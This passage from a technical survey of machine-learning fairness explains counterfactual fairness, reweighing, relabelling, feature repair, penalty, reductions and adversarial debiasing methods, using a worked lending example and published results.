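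Some of the work under review attributes the conflict between individual and group fairness to data shaped by social inequality rather than to opposing principles. Dwork and colleagues suggest one way to address this, by changing how similarity is measured. If unequal access to resources has held back group B, a regulator could decide to count B's strongest applicants as similar to group A's strongest, whatever their recorded incomes. Treating them alike would then serve both kinds of fairness, though people who reject the adjustment would still see unequal treatment.

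Many methods let developers choose how much weight to give each kind of fairness. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on setting those weights. Most tests of the methods rely on a few standard datasets, including COMPAS.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a person would have received the same prediction if their protected attribute had been different. Answering this requires a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their example, a car insurer wants to predict accidents:

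race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

Aggressive drivers are more likely to drive red cars, and so are members of one racial group. Aggressive driving causes accidents, but race does not. The insurer can see a driver's race and car but not how aggressively they drive.

To put numbers on this, let G be 1 for the group that prefers red cars and 0 for everyone else, and let U be aggressiveness. Suppose a driver's taste for red cars is X = G + U, and their expected accident costs are Y = U. For a driver with G = 1 and X = 3, the calculation has three steps:

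1. Infer the background factors. Since X = G + U, the driver's aggressiveness is 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change the attribute. Set G to 0 and leave U at 2.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute. The driver's taste for red cars becomes 0 + 2 = 2.

A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if its probabilities are the same with the actual attribute g as with any alternative g′, given what the insurer knows about the person:

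P(Ŷ with G set to g | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ with G set to g′ | X = x, G = g)

An insurer that ignores race and predicts costs from the car alone fails this test. If the groups are the same size and U has a variance of 1, least squares gives X a weight of 0.8, so this driver's predicted cost is 0.8 higher because of race. If the insurer includes race, least squares produces the prediction X − G, which is 2 in both worlds, so in this case the insurer has to use race to be fair by this test.

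The basic definition of counterfactual fairness treats every path from the attribute to the prediction as unfair. The simplest way to satisfy it is to use only factors that the attribute does not influence. Kusner and colleagues consider a world where prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, who default on loans more often because they are out of work. Even a perfect prediction of default would be counterfactually unfair there, although it would satisfy equalized odds.

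Race and sex influence so many features that there may be no usable ones left. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades for 21,790 American law students, and assumed that race and sex affected both earlier grades and entrance test scores. One of their models inferred a hidden variable, "knowledge", that was independent of race and sex. Another used only the part of each student's grades and scores that race and sex could not predict. These models had root mean squared errors of 0.929 and 0.918, respectively, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that included them.

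The models lost little accuracy, but the experiment can't establish that they are fair, because their fairness depends on the assumed causal graph. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same data, even when the data come from experiments.

Removing whatever race and sex can predict also gives each group the same average, which resembles demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly the same, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a counterfactually fair prediction satisfies demographic parity if it depends only on background factors that can be calculated exactly from the attribute and the features. The prediction may not satisfy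 demographic parity if those factors can only be estimated.

### Allowing some paths

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. Within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better, but they were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Sex could therefore affect admission along two paths, one direct and one through the choice of department.

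Kusner and colleagues suggest that the path through department is acceptable if applicants choose freely. They define a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness, which changes the attribute but holds the features on acceptable paths at their actual values. An admissions model could then use the applicant's department. But someone who believes that schools steered girls away from mathematics might not consider the choice free and might count the same path as unfair, and no one could settle that disagreement from the admissions figures.

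### Whether race or sex can be switched

Statisticians have long doubted that race can be a cause in this sense, because no experimenter can assign it to a person. The legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, considers this practical obstacle irrelevant. She argues that race is a social status created by institutions such as slavery, segregated housing and immigration law. Skin colour and names are only signs of that status, so changing one of them while holding everything else fixed does not isolate the effect of race.

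Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this objection to causal graphs. Using such a graph means assuming modularity, the property that one can alter any arrow and leave the rest intact. They compare sex with Catholicism. Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than effects of it, so it is unclear what "the effect of being Catholic" would mean without them. Similarly, they argue, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what sex means in our society.

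Their argument also casts doubt on the distinction between direct and indirect effects. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes. This may be irrational or unkind, but it isn't the kind of discrimination that worries people, because earlobes don't affect anyone's social position. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that if sex really were separate from all its supposed indirect effects, a "direct effect of sex" would be no different from the effect of earlobes in this example.

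Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race in a model is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all together is not. They call it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, since claims of unfairness rest on causal chains that start with race. Their reply answers the practical objection better than the conceptual one.

Path-specific methods partly answer the conceptual objection, because they can include effects of race that pass through housing or schooling. But as a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World explains, they still begin by changing the value of race at the top of a causal diagram.

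Another reply is to change only the race that the decision-maker perceives, an approach Kohler-Hausmann attributes to James Greiner and Donald Rubin. Researchers do this in audit studies by sending employers matching applications under names that suggest different races. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe changing perceived race as the predominant approach in causal inference. It makes the question answerable, but Kohler-Hausmann objects that it leaves out every effect race had on the applicants before they applied.

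A developer can run a similar test by changing the attribute in a model's input. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model's answers to prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute, and calls the property it tests "counterfactual fairness". Benítez-Peña and colleagues also define a counterfactual as the same person with only the attribute changed. Neither version recomputes the person's other features, so the insurer that ignored race and relied on red cars would pass.

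The objection is strongest against the claim that a model can show what would have happened to a particular person, and weaker against the calculations themselves. A law school could adjust scores for race and sex to compensate for unequal schooling without claiming to know how any applicant would have scored had their race or sex been different. The school would then need a moral argument for the adjustment, similar to those for demographic parity.

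### What someone who knows the field has to supply

An auditor can calculate a group metric from the data alone, but measuring individual fairness in lending also requires someone who understands lending to judge which applicants are similar. That person might have to decide whether ten years of repaying informal loans counts the same as ten years of repaying a bank. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that people who are similar in one context may not be similar in another, so a similarity measure designed for lending can't simply be reused for bail.

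Counterfactual fairness requires an expert to specify which features race or sex influences, what hidden factors are involved, and how they combine. The path-specific version also requires a judgement about which influences are acceptable. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, someone must first explain what belonging to a particular race or sex consists of.

Mistakes in these judgements are hard to detect because the metric assumes they are correct. If the similarity measure ignores informal loans, a lender that turns away reliable borrowers because they have no bank record can still appear fair.

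## Pre-processing: changing the training data

Pre-processing methods address gaps between groups before training. The developer edits or reweights the training records and then trains a model on them in the usual way, so most of these methods work with nearly any learning algorithm.

Every edit to the training data implies that something in the records is wrong or should not count. Whether a method corrects the data or falsifies them depends on facts and value judgments that the records don't contain.

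### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the "construct space", the qualities a decision-maker would ideally judge, from the "observed space", the features it can observe. A college might want to admit applicants who persevere, but it can see only their questionnaire scores. Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who calls a decision fair is assuming something about how the two spaces relate.

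One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that people who look similar in the observed features really are similar. Formally, the distance between any two people is nearly the same in both spaces. The other, "we're all equal", is that all groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter. Any large gap between groups in the observed features must then come from faulty measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American students.

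"We're all equal" also has a moral version. Groups may differ in achievement today because of circumstances outside their members' control, such as poor local schools, and a college may therefore decide to treat the groups as equal. Both versions use the same mathematics, but evidence could refute only the factual version.

If the "what you see is what you get" assumption holds, a rule that treats similar records similarly also treats similar people similarly. Giving every group the same distribution of decisions introduces no bias between groups if "we're all equal" holds, but if the groups actually differ, some members of the better-qualified group get worse decisions than less qualified members of the other. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that the true rates are usually impossible to measure, so the data can't be used to determine which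 assumption holds. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces the supposed conflict between individual and group metrics to these assumptions, since each family of metrics has versions that fit either one.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give every training record a weight that depends only on its group and label:

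weight(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

The top of the fraction is the share of people who would have that combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share who actually have it. In the lending example, half of the applicants belong to A and half would repay. If group and label were unrelated, 25% of applicants would be repayers in A. The actual share is 56 out of 200, or 28%, so each of these applicants gets a weight of 0.25/0.28, or about 0.89.

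| Group and label | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 56 | 0.89 | 50 |
| A, would default | 44 | 1.14 | 50 |
| B, would repay | 44 | 1.14 | 50 |
| B, would default | 56 | 0.89 | 50 |

The weighted repayment rate is now 50% in both groups. During training, the algorithm counts each record's error in proportion to its weight w. With least squares, for example, it minimises the sum of w × (r(x) − y)². The result is an ordinary model that doesn't require an applicant's group as an input.

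Equal repayment rates in the training data don't guarantee equal approval rates, because the weights remove the link between group and label but not the link between group and features. Suppose the score band is the only feature. Across both groups, the weighted repayment rates are 21% in the low band, 50% in the middle band and 79% in the high band, compared with 20%, 50% and 80% before. With a threshold of two-thirds, the lender would make the same decisions as before, approving 40% of A and 20% of B.

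If the model uses group membership as an input, reweighing may even reverse the gap. In the middle band, the weighted repayment rate is 44% for A and 56% for B. A lender with a threshold of 55% would approve B's middle band but not A's, and would therefore approve 60% of B and 40% of A overall.

The documentation of AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, describes reweighing as a way "to ensure fairness before classification". Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on the altered data is "likely" to discriminate less. They tested this on census records of 48,842 people, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the data, men were 19 percentage points more likely than women to be labelled high-income. Reweighing narrowed the gap in the trained models' predictions, but relabelling and one form of resampling generally gave better combinations of accuracy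 and parity.

Reweighing removes the difference in base rates between groups, which makes sense under the assumption that "we're all equal". In the lending example, that assumption is false as a factual claim, because the labels are correct and the groups do repay at different rates. A lender could defend the weights only on moral grounds.

Kamiran and Calders intend their methods for both situations. Their examples include an employment bureau whose records reflect companies' preference for white men in senior posts, and a bank that uses ethnicity to guess whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. The bank's labels may be accurate, and removing the difference between ethnic groups will make its risk estimates worse.

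### Relabelling and resampling

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes some of the labels outright. The developer first trains a preliminary model that ranks everyone by their chance of a positive label. In the disadvantaged group, the developer takes the highest-ranking records with negative labels and makes them positive. In the other group, the lowest-ranking records with positive labels become negative. If d is the gap in base rates, the number of records to change in each group is

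M = d × n_A × n_B / (n_A + n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups. For the lending example, M is 0.12 × 100 × 100 / 200, or 6. Six defaulters in B become repayers on paper, four from the high band and two from the middle. Six repayers in A become defaulters, four from the low band and two from the middle. Each group then has 50 repayers.

Relabelling is a reasonable correction if a prejudiced manager wrote the labels. Kamiran and Calders assume that prejudice mostly affects borderline cases. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, a chapter of an online course text, describes relabelling as an attempt to mitigate historical bias. In the lending example, though, all 12 new labels are false.

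They would not change the lender's decisions either. A model given only the score bands would now estimate repayment at 13%, 50% and 87%, and the lender would again approve only the high band. Relabelling probably worked better on the census data because those records included marital status and whether a person was a husband or a wife. These features largely reveal a person's sex, so a model can respond to the changed labels even when sex isn't one of its inputs.

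Some learning algorithms can't use weights, and for these Kamiran and Calders suggest resampling. The developer duplicates or drops records until each combination of group and label has the size it would have if the two were unrelated, which is 50 records in the lending example. The developer can pick these records at random (uniform sampling) or use a preliminary model to pick those nearest the decision boundary (preferential sampling). With preferential sampling, the gap in a decision tree's census predictions fell from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

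The results depend on the learning algorithm as well as the data. Kamiran and Calders relabelled the census data and trained models that predict each person's label from the k most similar people. As they raised k from 1 to 19, accuracy improved but more of the gap remained. A few changed labels make less difference when each prediction averages more neighbours.

Kamiran and Calders also calculated the minimum amount of accuracy a perfect predictor would have to lose to reach parity. If the number of approvals stays fixed, closing the gap by one percentage point lowers accuracy by 2 × (A's share of applicants) × (B's share) percentage points. In the lending example that is half a point, so a lender with perfect foresight would lose 6 points of accuracy by closing its 12-point gap. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels, and they acknowledge that insisting on it is debatable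 when the labels come from a biased process.

*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces Correlation Tuning, which changes people's recorded group rather than their labels. It records some people with positive labels in the advantaged group as members of the other group. In the lending example, moving 12 of A's repayers to B would leave A with 44 repayers and 44 defaulters and B with 56 of each. Proxies can still keep a gap open after this change, so a second version searches for the number of changes that gives the best results in the trained model.

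Xiao and colleagues tested the method on ten prediction tasks with six types of model. On average, it reduced gaps in selection rates by 47% and gaps in true positive rates by 51%. However, changing someone's recorded group will have no effect on the model if the lender excludes group membership from its features.

### Repairing the features

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that changes the features but not the labels. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian co-wrote both this paper and the later "abstraction traps" critique.

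They start with a test of whether a dataset could produce disparate impact at all. Suppose a model selects a share b of the minority group and fails the four-fifths rule, so that it selects at least b/0.8, or 1.25b, of the majority. An auditor could then use the model's decisions to guess group membership, by assuming that everyone selected belongs to the majority and everyone else to the minority. The guess is wrong for a share b of the minority and for at most 1 − 1.25b of the majority, so the average of the two error rates is at most

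[b + (1 − 1.25b)] / 2 = 1/2 − b/8

If nobody can predict group membership from the features with an error this low, any model that uses those features and selects a share b of the minority will pass the four-fifths rule. For the lender in the example, b is 0.2 and the limit is 47.5%. Guessing applicants' groups from the lender's decisions is wrong for 20% of B and 60% of A. The average error is 40%, which is below the limit, so the dataset fails the test.

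The disparate impact remover fixes such a dataset by making the groups indistinguishable on each feature. It finds each person's rank within their group and replaces their value with the one at the same rank in a common distribution. With two groups, the new value is halfway between the groups' values at that rank. Feldman and colleagues compare this to a Texas law that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university.

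In the paper's invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both groups' scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's original average, so both end up with 625. A woman who scored 500 gets about 438. Because the same original score is repaired differently for men and women, the decision-maker has to know each new applicant's sex, which could lead to a claim of disparate treatment. Reweighing and relabelling use the protected attribute only during training.

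Applying the method to the repayment estimates in the lending example gives the following scores:

| Position within own group | Score in A | Score in B | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second fifth | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Middle fifth | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fourth fifth | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Highest fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With a threshold of two-thirds, the lender now approves 20 people in each group. Twenty high-band applicants in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one. Researchers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The 40 high-band applicants in A had identical scores, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which 20 keep their loans. With a threshold of 60%, the lender would instead approve 40 people in each group, including 20 from B's middle band.

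The guarantee of parity applies to a single feature. When there are several, Feldman and colleagues repair each one separately, so combinations of features can still reveal a person's group. Suppose that in group A the people with the highest incomes also have the largest debts, while in group B they have the smallest. After the repair, incomes and debts each have the same distribution in both groups, but an applicant with a high income and large debts must still come from group A.

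The method also works only on numerical or ordered features, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their experiments. They measured each model's average accuracy across positive and negative labels. On census income data, a full repair by sex reduced this accuracy only from about 74% to 72%, but on German credit data, a repair by age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A developer can preserve more accuracy by moving each value only part of the way to its target, but part of the gap between groups will then remain.

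The disparate impact remover applies the "we're all equal" assumption to the features, but it also assumes that the labels and the ranking within each group are accurate. These assumptions fit an entrance exam that underrates one group by a similar amount across the score range, provided the college measures students' later performance well. They don't fit the lending example, because the higher scores in A reflect a real difference in repayment.

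### Learned representations

In 2013 Richard Zemel and co-authors proposed replacing the features altogether, in a method known as learned fair representations. It describes each applicant by their resemblance to a small set of "prototypes", or artificial typical applicants, using probabilities that add up to one. The prediction uses only these probabilities. An algorithm chooses the prototypes and the prediction rule together by minimising

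a × (parity loss) + b × (reconstruction loss) + c × (prediction loss)

The parity loss adds up the absolute differences between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype. If the three score bands in the lending example were prototypes, and each applicant matched one of them exactly, the parity loss would be |0.2 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.2|, or 0.4. The reconstruction loss is the squared error in recovering the original features from the probabilities, and it penalises discarding information that distinguishes one individual from another. The prediction loss penalises wrong predictions of the label. The developer chooses the weights a, b and c.

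Feldman and colleagues say the method combines individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues defined it, with a group criterion. The parity loss reflects the assumption that "we're all equal", while the other two reflect the assumption that the recorded features and labels are worth preserving. Choosing the weights is therefore partly a choice between these assumptions.

Even a parity loss of zero means only that the groups' average scores are equal. If everyone in one group scores 60%, while half of the other group scores 30% and half scores 90%, both groups average 60%. But a lender with a threshold of two-thirds would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second.

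Optimized pre-processing, by Flavio Calmon and co-authors, can change features and labels together. It turns one kind of record into another with probabilities calculated to weaken the link between group and outcome while limiting how much any individual's record changes. Xiao and colleagues object that such extensive changes make it hard to balance fairness and performance well.

### Learning the weights

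Kamiran and Calders's formula gives the same weights whatever model the developer trains. Some recent methods instead set the weights based on how they affect a particular model.

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model normally and then estimates how removing each record would change the model's errors on each group. It uses influence functions, which approximate this effect from the slope and curvature of the model's error, instead of retraining the model for every record. One version gives the same lower weight to all records whose removal would reduce errors on the disadvantaged group and increase them on the other. Another gives each harmful record its own weight. Both limit the loss of overall performance.

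Yang and colleagues tested the method on 28 combinations of seven datasets and four fairness metrics. With logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the single-weight version reduced the disparity by more than half in 17 combinations, and the version with individual weights did so in 19. Both versions measure errors against the recorded labels, so they depend on those labels being right. If an employer's records reflect a manager's prejudice, either version could produce a model that reproduces the manager's decisions equally well for both groups.

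*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared equal weights, Kamiran and Calders's weights, and weights found by a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, tests a model trained with each, and combines and alters the best sets over 50 generations. As in reweighing, all records with the same group and label get the same weight.

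They used 11 datasets, two of them from screening for depression around childbirth, and repeated each experiment on 20 random splits of the data. For each method, they kept the models that no other model beat on both prediction and fairness, and scored the range of trade-offs those models offered. The number of datasets on which the evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives depended on what the algorithm was optimising:

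| Measure of prediction | Demographic parity | Equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| AUC | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

Across all the datasets, Kamiran and Calders's weights did not differ significantly from equal weights on either fairness metric. But the comparison somewhat favours the genetic algorithm. It could try a thousand sets of weights per experiment, while each alternative used one set with a thousand random seeds, and the scoring rewards variety.

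Saini and colleagues suggest that demographic parity was easier to improve because a model can satisfy it by treating people worse. In their invented example, a model approves three of the four people in one group and neither of the two in the other. After reweighting, it approves one of the four and still neither of the two. The gap in approval rates falls from 75 to 25 percentage points, and accuracy stays at 67%. But their measure of unequal false negative rates also falls by half in this example, so treating people worse can't alone explain why the results differed between the two metrics.

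## In-processing: putting fairness into the training objective

Ordinary training minimises the model's average error on past records, so a gap between groups matters only if closing it would reduce that error. In-processing methods add a penalty for the gap, set a limit on it, or train a second model to detect it. All of them require data on each person's group during training, and some also use it when making decisions.

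### Penalties and limits

A penalty method minimises

average loss + η × unfairness

where the loss measures how wrong the model is about one person, and η is a number the developer chooses. A larger η gives up more accuracy for a smaller gap.

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, measure unfairness by mutual information, which expresses how much a person's group reveals about the prediction they receive:

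Σ P(D = d, G = g) × ln [ P(D = d, G = g) / (P(D = d) × P(G = g)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of decision d and group g. It is zero when decisions are independent of group, which is demographic parity. For the approvals in the lending example, it is 0.024.

A training algorithm can't easily reduce this number, because it makes small changes to the model and keeps those that improve the objective. A small change usually moves nobody across the threshold, so approvals stay the same and the algorithm has no slope to follow. Kamishima and colleagues therefore calculate the penalty from the model's estimated probabilities, which shift with even small changes. In the lending example, these probabilities average 56% in A and 44% in B, which gives a mutual information of only 0.007. The penalty reflects this 12-point gap, but the lender's threshold turns it into a 20-point gap in approvals.

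Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on 16,281 census records, predicting high income with sex as the protected attribute:

| Penalty weight η | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.1% | 18.9 points |
| 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 points |
| 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 points |
| 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 point |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because only about 24% of the people in the data had high incomes, so a model that labelled everyone low-income would have been right 76% of the time, with no gap. The penalty also creates many local minima, where no small change helps even though a better model exists elsewhere. On synthetic data, results became unstable once η exceeded 200. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, extends the same penalty to combinations of attributes and to predictions with more than two outcomes.

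Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, use a stand-in that avoids local minima for simple models such as logistic regression. These models draw a boundary between approval and refusal, and each applicant lies at some distance d(x) from it, positive on the approval side and negative on the other. Training minimises the loss subject to

| average of (g − ḡ) × d(x) | ≤ c

where g is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of B, and ḡ is the average of g. The quantity between the bars is the covariance between group and distance. If the groups are the same size, it equals a quarter of the difference between their average distances.

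As with learned fair representations, making the averages equal doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed the link between covariance and selection rates empirically. Tightening the limit on covariance brought the rates closer together on both of their datasets. But on one, which recorded whether a bank's clients took up a savings product, the model did this entirely by giving fewer people in the favoured group a positive prediction. Their second formulation minimises the covariance subject to a limit on the loss, and can protect chosen individuals from losing a positive prediction.

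### The reductions approach

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, apply the limit to the selection rates themselves. For demographic parity, they solve

minimise err(Q) subject to |P(D = 1 | G = g) − P(D = 1)| ≤ ε for every group g

Here Q is a randomised mixture of models, err(Q) is its error rate, and ε is the tolerated gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate. For each applicant, the lender draws one model at random from the mixture and follows its decision. Changing the probabilities in the mixture changes the selection rates smoothly, even though each model makes yes-or-no decisions.

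To solve the problem, they give each limit k a price λₖ, which is zero or more, and combine everything into a single quantity called the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λₖ × (violationₖ − ε)

Each group has two limits, one against selecting too many of its members and one against selecting too few. Agarwal and colleagues treat the Lagrangian as the score in a game. One player chooses models to make it small, and the other sets prices, up to a total of B, to make it large. A round works as follows:

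1. The price-setter announces the prices. In the first round they are all equal and cancel out, so the first model is an ordinary one.
2. The other player converts the prices into costs and retrains. If the model has been selecting too many people from A, each approval in A now carries a surcharge and each approval in B a discount. In practice, this means changing the weights of the training records and sometimes flipping their labels.
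3. The price-setter checks the new model and raises the price of any limit it breaks.

The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by switching strategy. The final mixture gives equal weight to the model from every round.

Suppose the lender in the example wants exact parity and lets the model use group membership. A high-band loan earns 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 units on average, so a surcharge below 0.4 doesn't change the model's decisions. Once the surcharge passes 0.4, the best model rejects everyone in A. A's approval rate is then below B's, so the surcharge falls. Training alternates between the two models, and the final mixture uses each about half the time. High-band applicants in A therefore have about a 50% chance of a loan, while those in B are certain to get one.

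Both groups have an approval rate of 20%, and the lender's expected profit falls from 24 units to 16. The method levels down by taking loans away from randomly chosen members of A. The lender could have reached parity without taking any loans away from A by approving half of B's middle band, for a profit of 14. The method does not select that option because its objective includes only the cost of errors and the size of the gap.

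Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mixture's error exceeds that of the best fair mixture by at most 2ν, plus a term that typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of training records. The mixture may exceed each limit by (1 + 2ν)/B, plus a term that shrinks as the group gets larger, so the guarantee is weaker for small groups. The guarantee also assumes that every retraining finds the best possible model, which the logistic regression and decision trees in their experiments do only approximately.

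The main drawback is repeated training. For demographic parity with m groups, the game may last up to 16B² × ln(2m + 1)/ν² rounds. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.05, it may take about a million rounds to guarantee that each group's selection rate exceeds its limit by no more than 11 percentage points on the training data. This is a worst case, and the game stops as soon as it meets the condition.

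A developer who doesn't want random decisions can try a grid of weights on the fairness constraints and pick one of the resulting models. Demographic parity requires a search over one weight with two groups and three weights with four groups. Equalized odds with four groups requires six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

The method can enforce demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not calibration or predictive parity, because those metrics are calculated only over people with a given score or decision, and that group changes with the model. It works with almost any learning algorithm, which makes it a good example of the portable tools that the "abstraction traps" critique is about. On four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, it removed most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch occupation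 data, where errors rose the most in relative terms. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested it on artificial records generated to protect privacy. Unlike the grid search, the version with a mixture consistently improved fairness, though only moderately.

### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models against each other. The predictor estimates the label, and the adversary predicts the person's group from the predictor's output. If even the best possible adversary does no better with the output than without it, the output contains no information about group, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the output improves its predictions only if it adds information about group that the label doesn't already provide.

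Both models learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a model's loss is the direction in which changing its weights would increase the loss fastest, so ordinary training steps the opposite way. Write P for the gradient of the predictor's own loss, and A for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both taken with respect to the predictor's weights. The predictor steps against

P − (projection of P onto A) − αA

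The projection is the part of P that lies along A. Subtracting it prevents the predictor from improving in a way that also helps the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's task harder, and α controls how strongly.

For example, suppose the predictor has two weights, with P = (3, 1), A = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection, the expression is (2.5, 1), and stepping against it lowers the first weight, which helps the adversary. With the projection, the expression is (−0.5, 1), so the step raises the first weight, which hurts the adversary, and lowers the second, which improves the prediction.

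In an experiment with invented data, Zhang and colleagues gave the predictor a person's group r and a feature u that was higher on average in one group. Ordinary training produced 0.7u + 0.7r, while adversarial training produced 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which subtracts the group's advantage from the feature. The insurer in the red-car example needed the same correction to satisfy counterfactual fairness.

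They also trained an income model on census data to satisfy equalized odds between men and women. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates became nearly equal:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

This barely helped high-earning women. The model correctly identified 327 of 590, up from 325, and it correctly identified 222 fewer of the 3,256 high-earning men. The gap in false negative rates closed almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. It also wrongly predicted high incomes for more than twice as many lower-earning women as before.

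Adversarial training is often unstable because each model's best parameters depend on the other's. As a simplified case, suppose the predictor controls a number w and is trained to minimize w × u, while the adversary controls u and is trained to maximize it. The game balances at w = u = 0. But if both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the pair (w, u) circles this point and moves about 0.5% further away each round, so after 500 rounds it is 12 times as far away as at the start. The reductions approach handles cycling by averaging over all rounds, whereas adversarial debiasing normally keeps only the final model.

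Zhang and colleagues prove that training achieves the desired metric if the models converge and the adversary's loss has a certain shape, but they acknowledge that the loss usually lacks that shape when the models are neural networks. In their census experiment, the first attempts often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They had to increase α and reduce the predictor's step size as training went on, and they describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy".

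A predictor trained to hide a private attribute from one adversary may still reveal it to another. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, observe that a newly trained attacker can generally still detect private attributes in language models after adversarial training. They used several adversaries and pushed each to rely on different information, which reduced bias further and made training more stable.

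### Hidden differential treatment through proxies

Many in-processing methods use the protected attribute in training but withhold it from the finished model. Zafar and colleagues present this as a way to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such models still treat groups differently, but less openly and less efficiently.

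If the remaining features fully reveal a person's group, a flexible enough model can apply any rule it could have applied using the attribute itself. If they only partly reveal it, the model has to favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with invented hiring records in which employers had considered only work experience. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tended to have longer hair. Zafar and colleagues' method nearly equalised hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, while some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

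Real applications to a master's programme in computer science showed a similar pattern. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated prejudice by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They applied the same method to about 4,500 applications held back for testing. It switched 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including five women whose other features, such as their interests, were more typical of men.

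Once a lender has decided how many people to approve in each group, it makes the fewest mistakes by setting a separate threshold for each group and approving the applicants most likely to repay. Any other rule with the same approval rates must replace some of them with applicants less likely to repay.

The loss can be large. In the lending example, a group-blind model can reach parity only by treating the low band like the high one. Because a low-band loan loses 1.4 units on average, refusing everybody is the most profitable way to do this. If the model could use group membership, the lender could reach parity and still earn 16 units. The lender could also recover the 16 units by adding a feature that reveals group membership but is unrelated to repayment. Lipton and colleagues warn that group-blind methods give developers an incentive to add such features.

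They compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The figures below are the disadvantaged group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% is parity. The thresholds matched the accuracy of the group-blind method.

| Prediction | No fairness method | Group-blind method | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
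| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departure | 65% | 69% | 100% |
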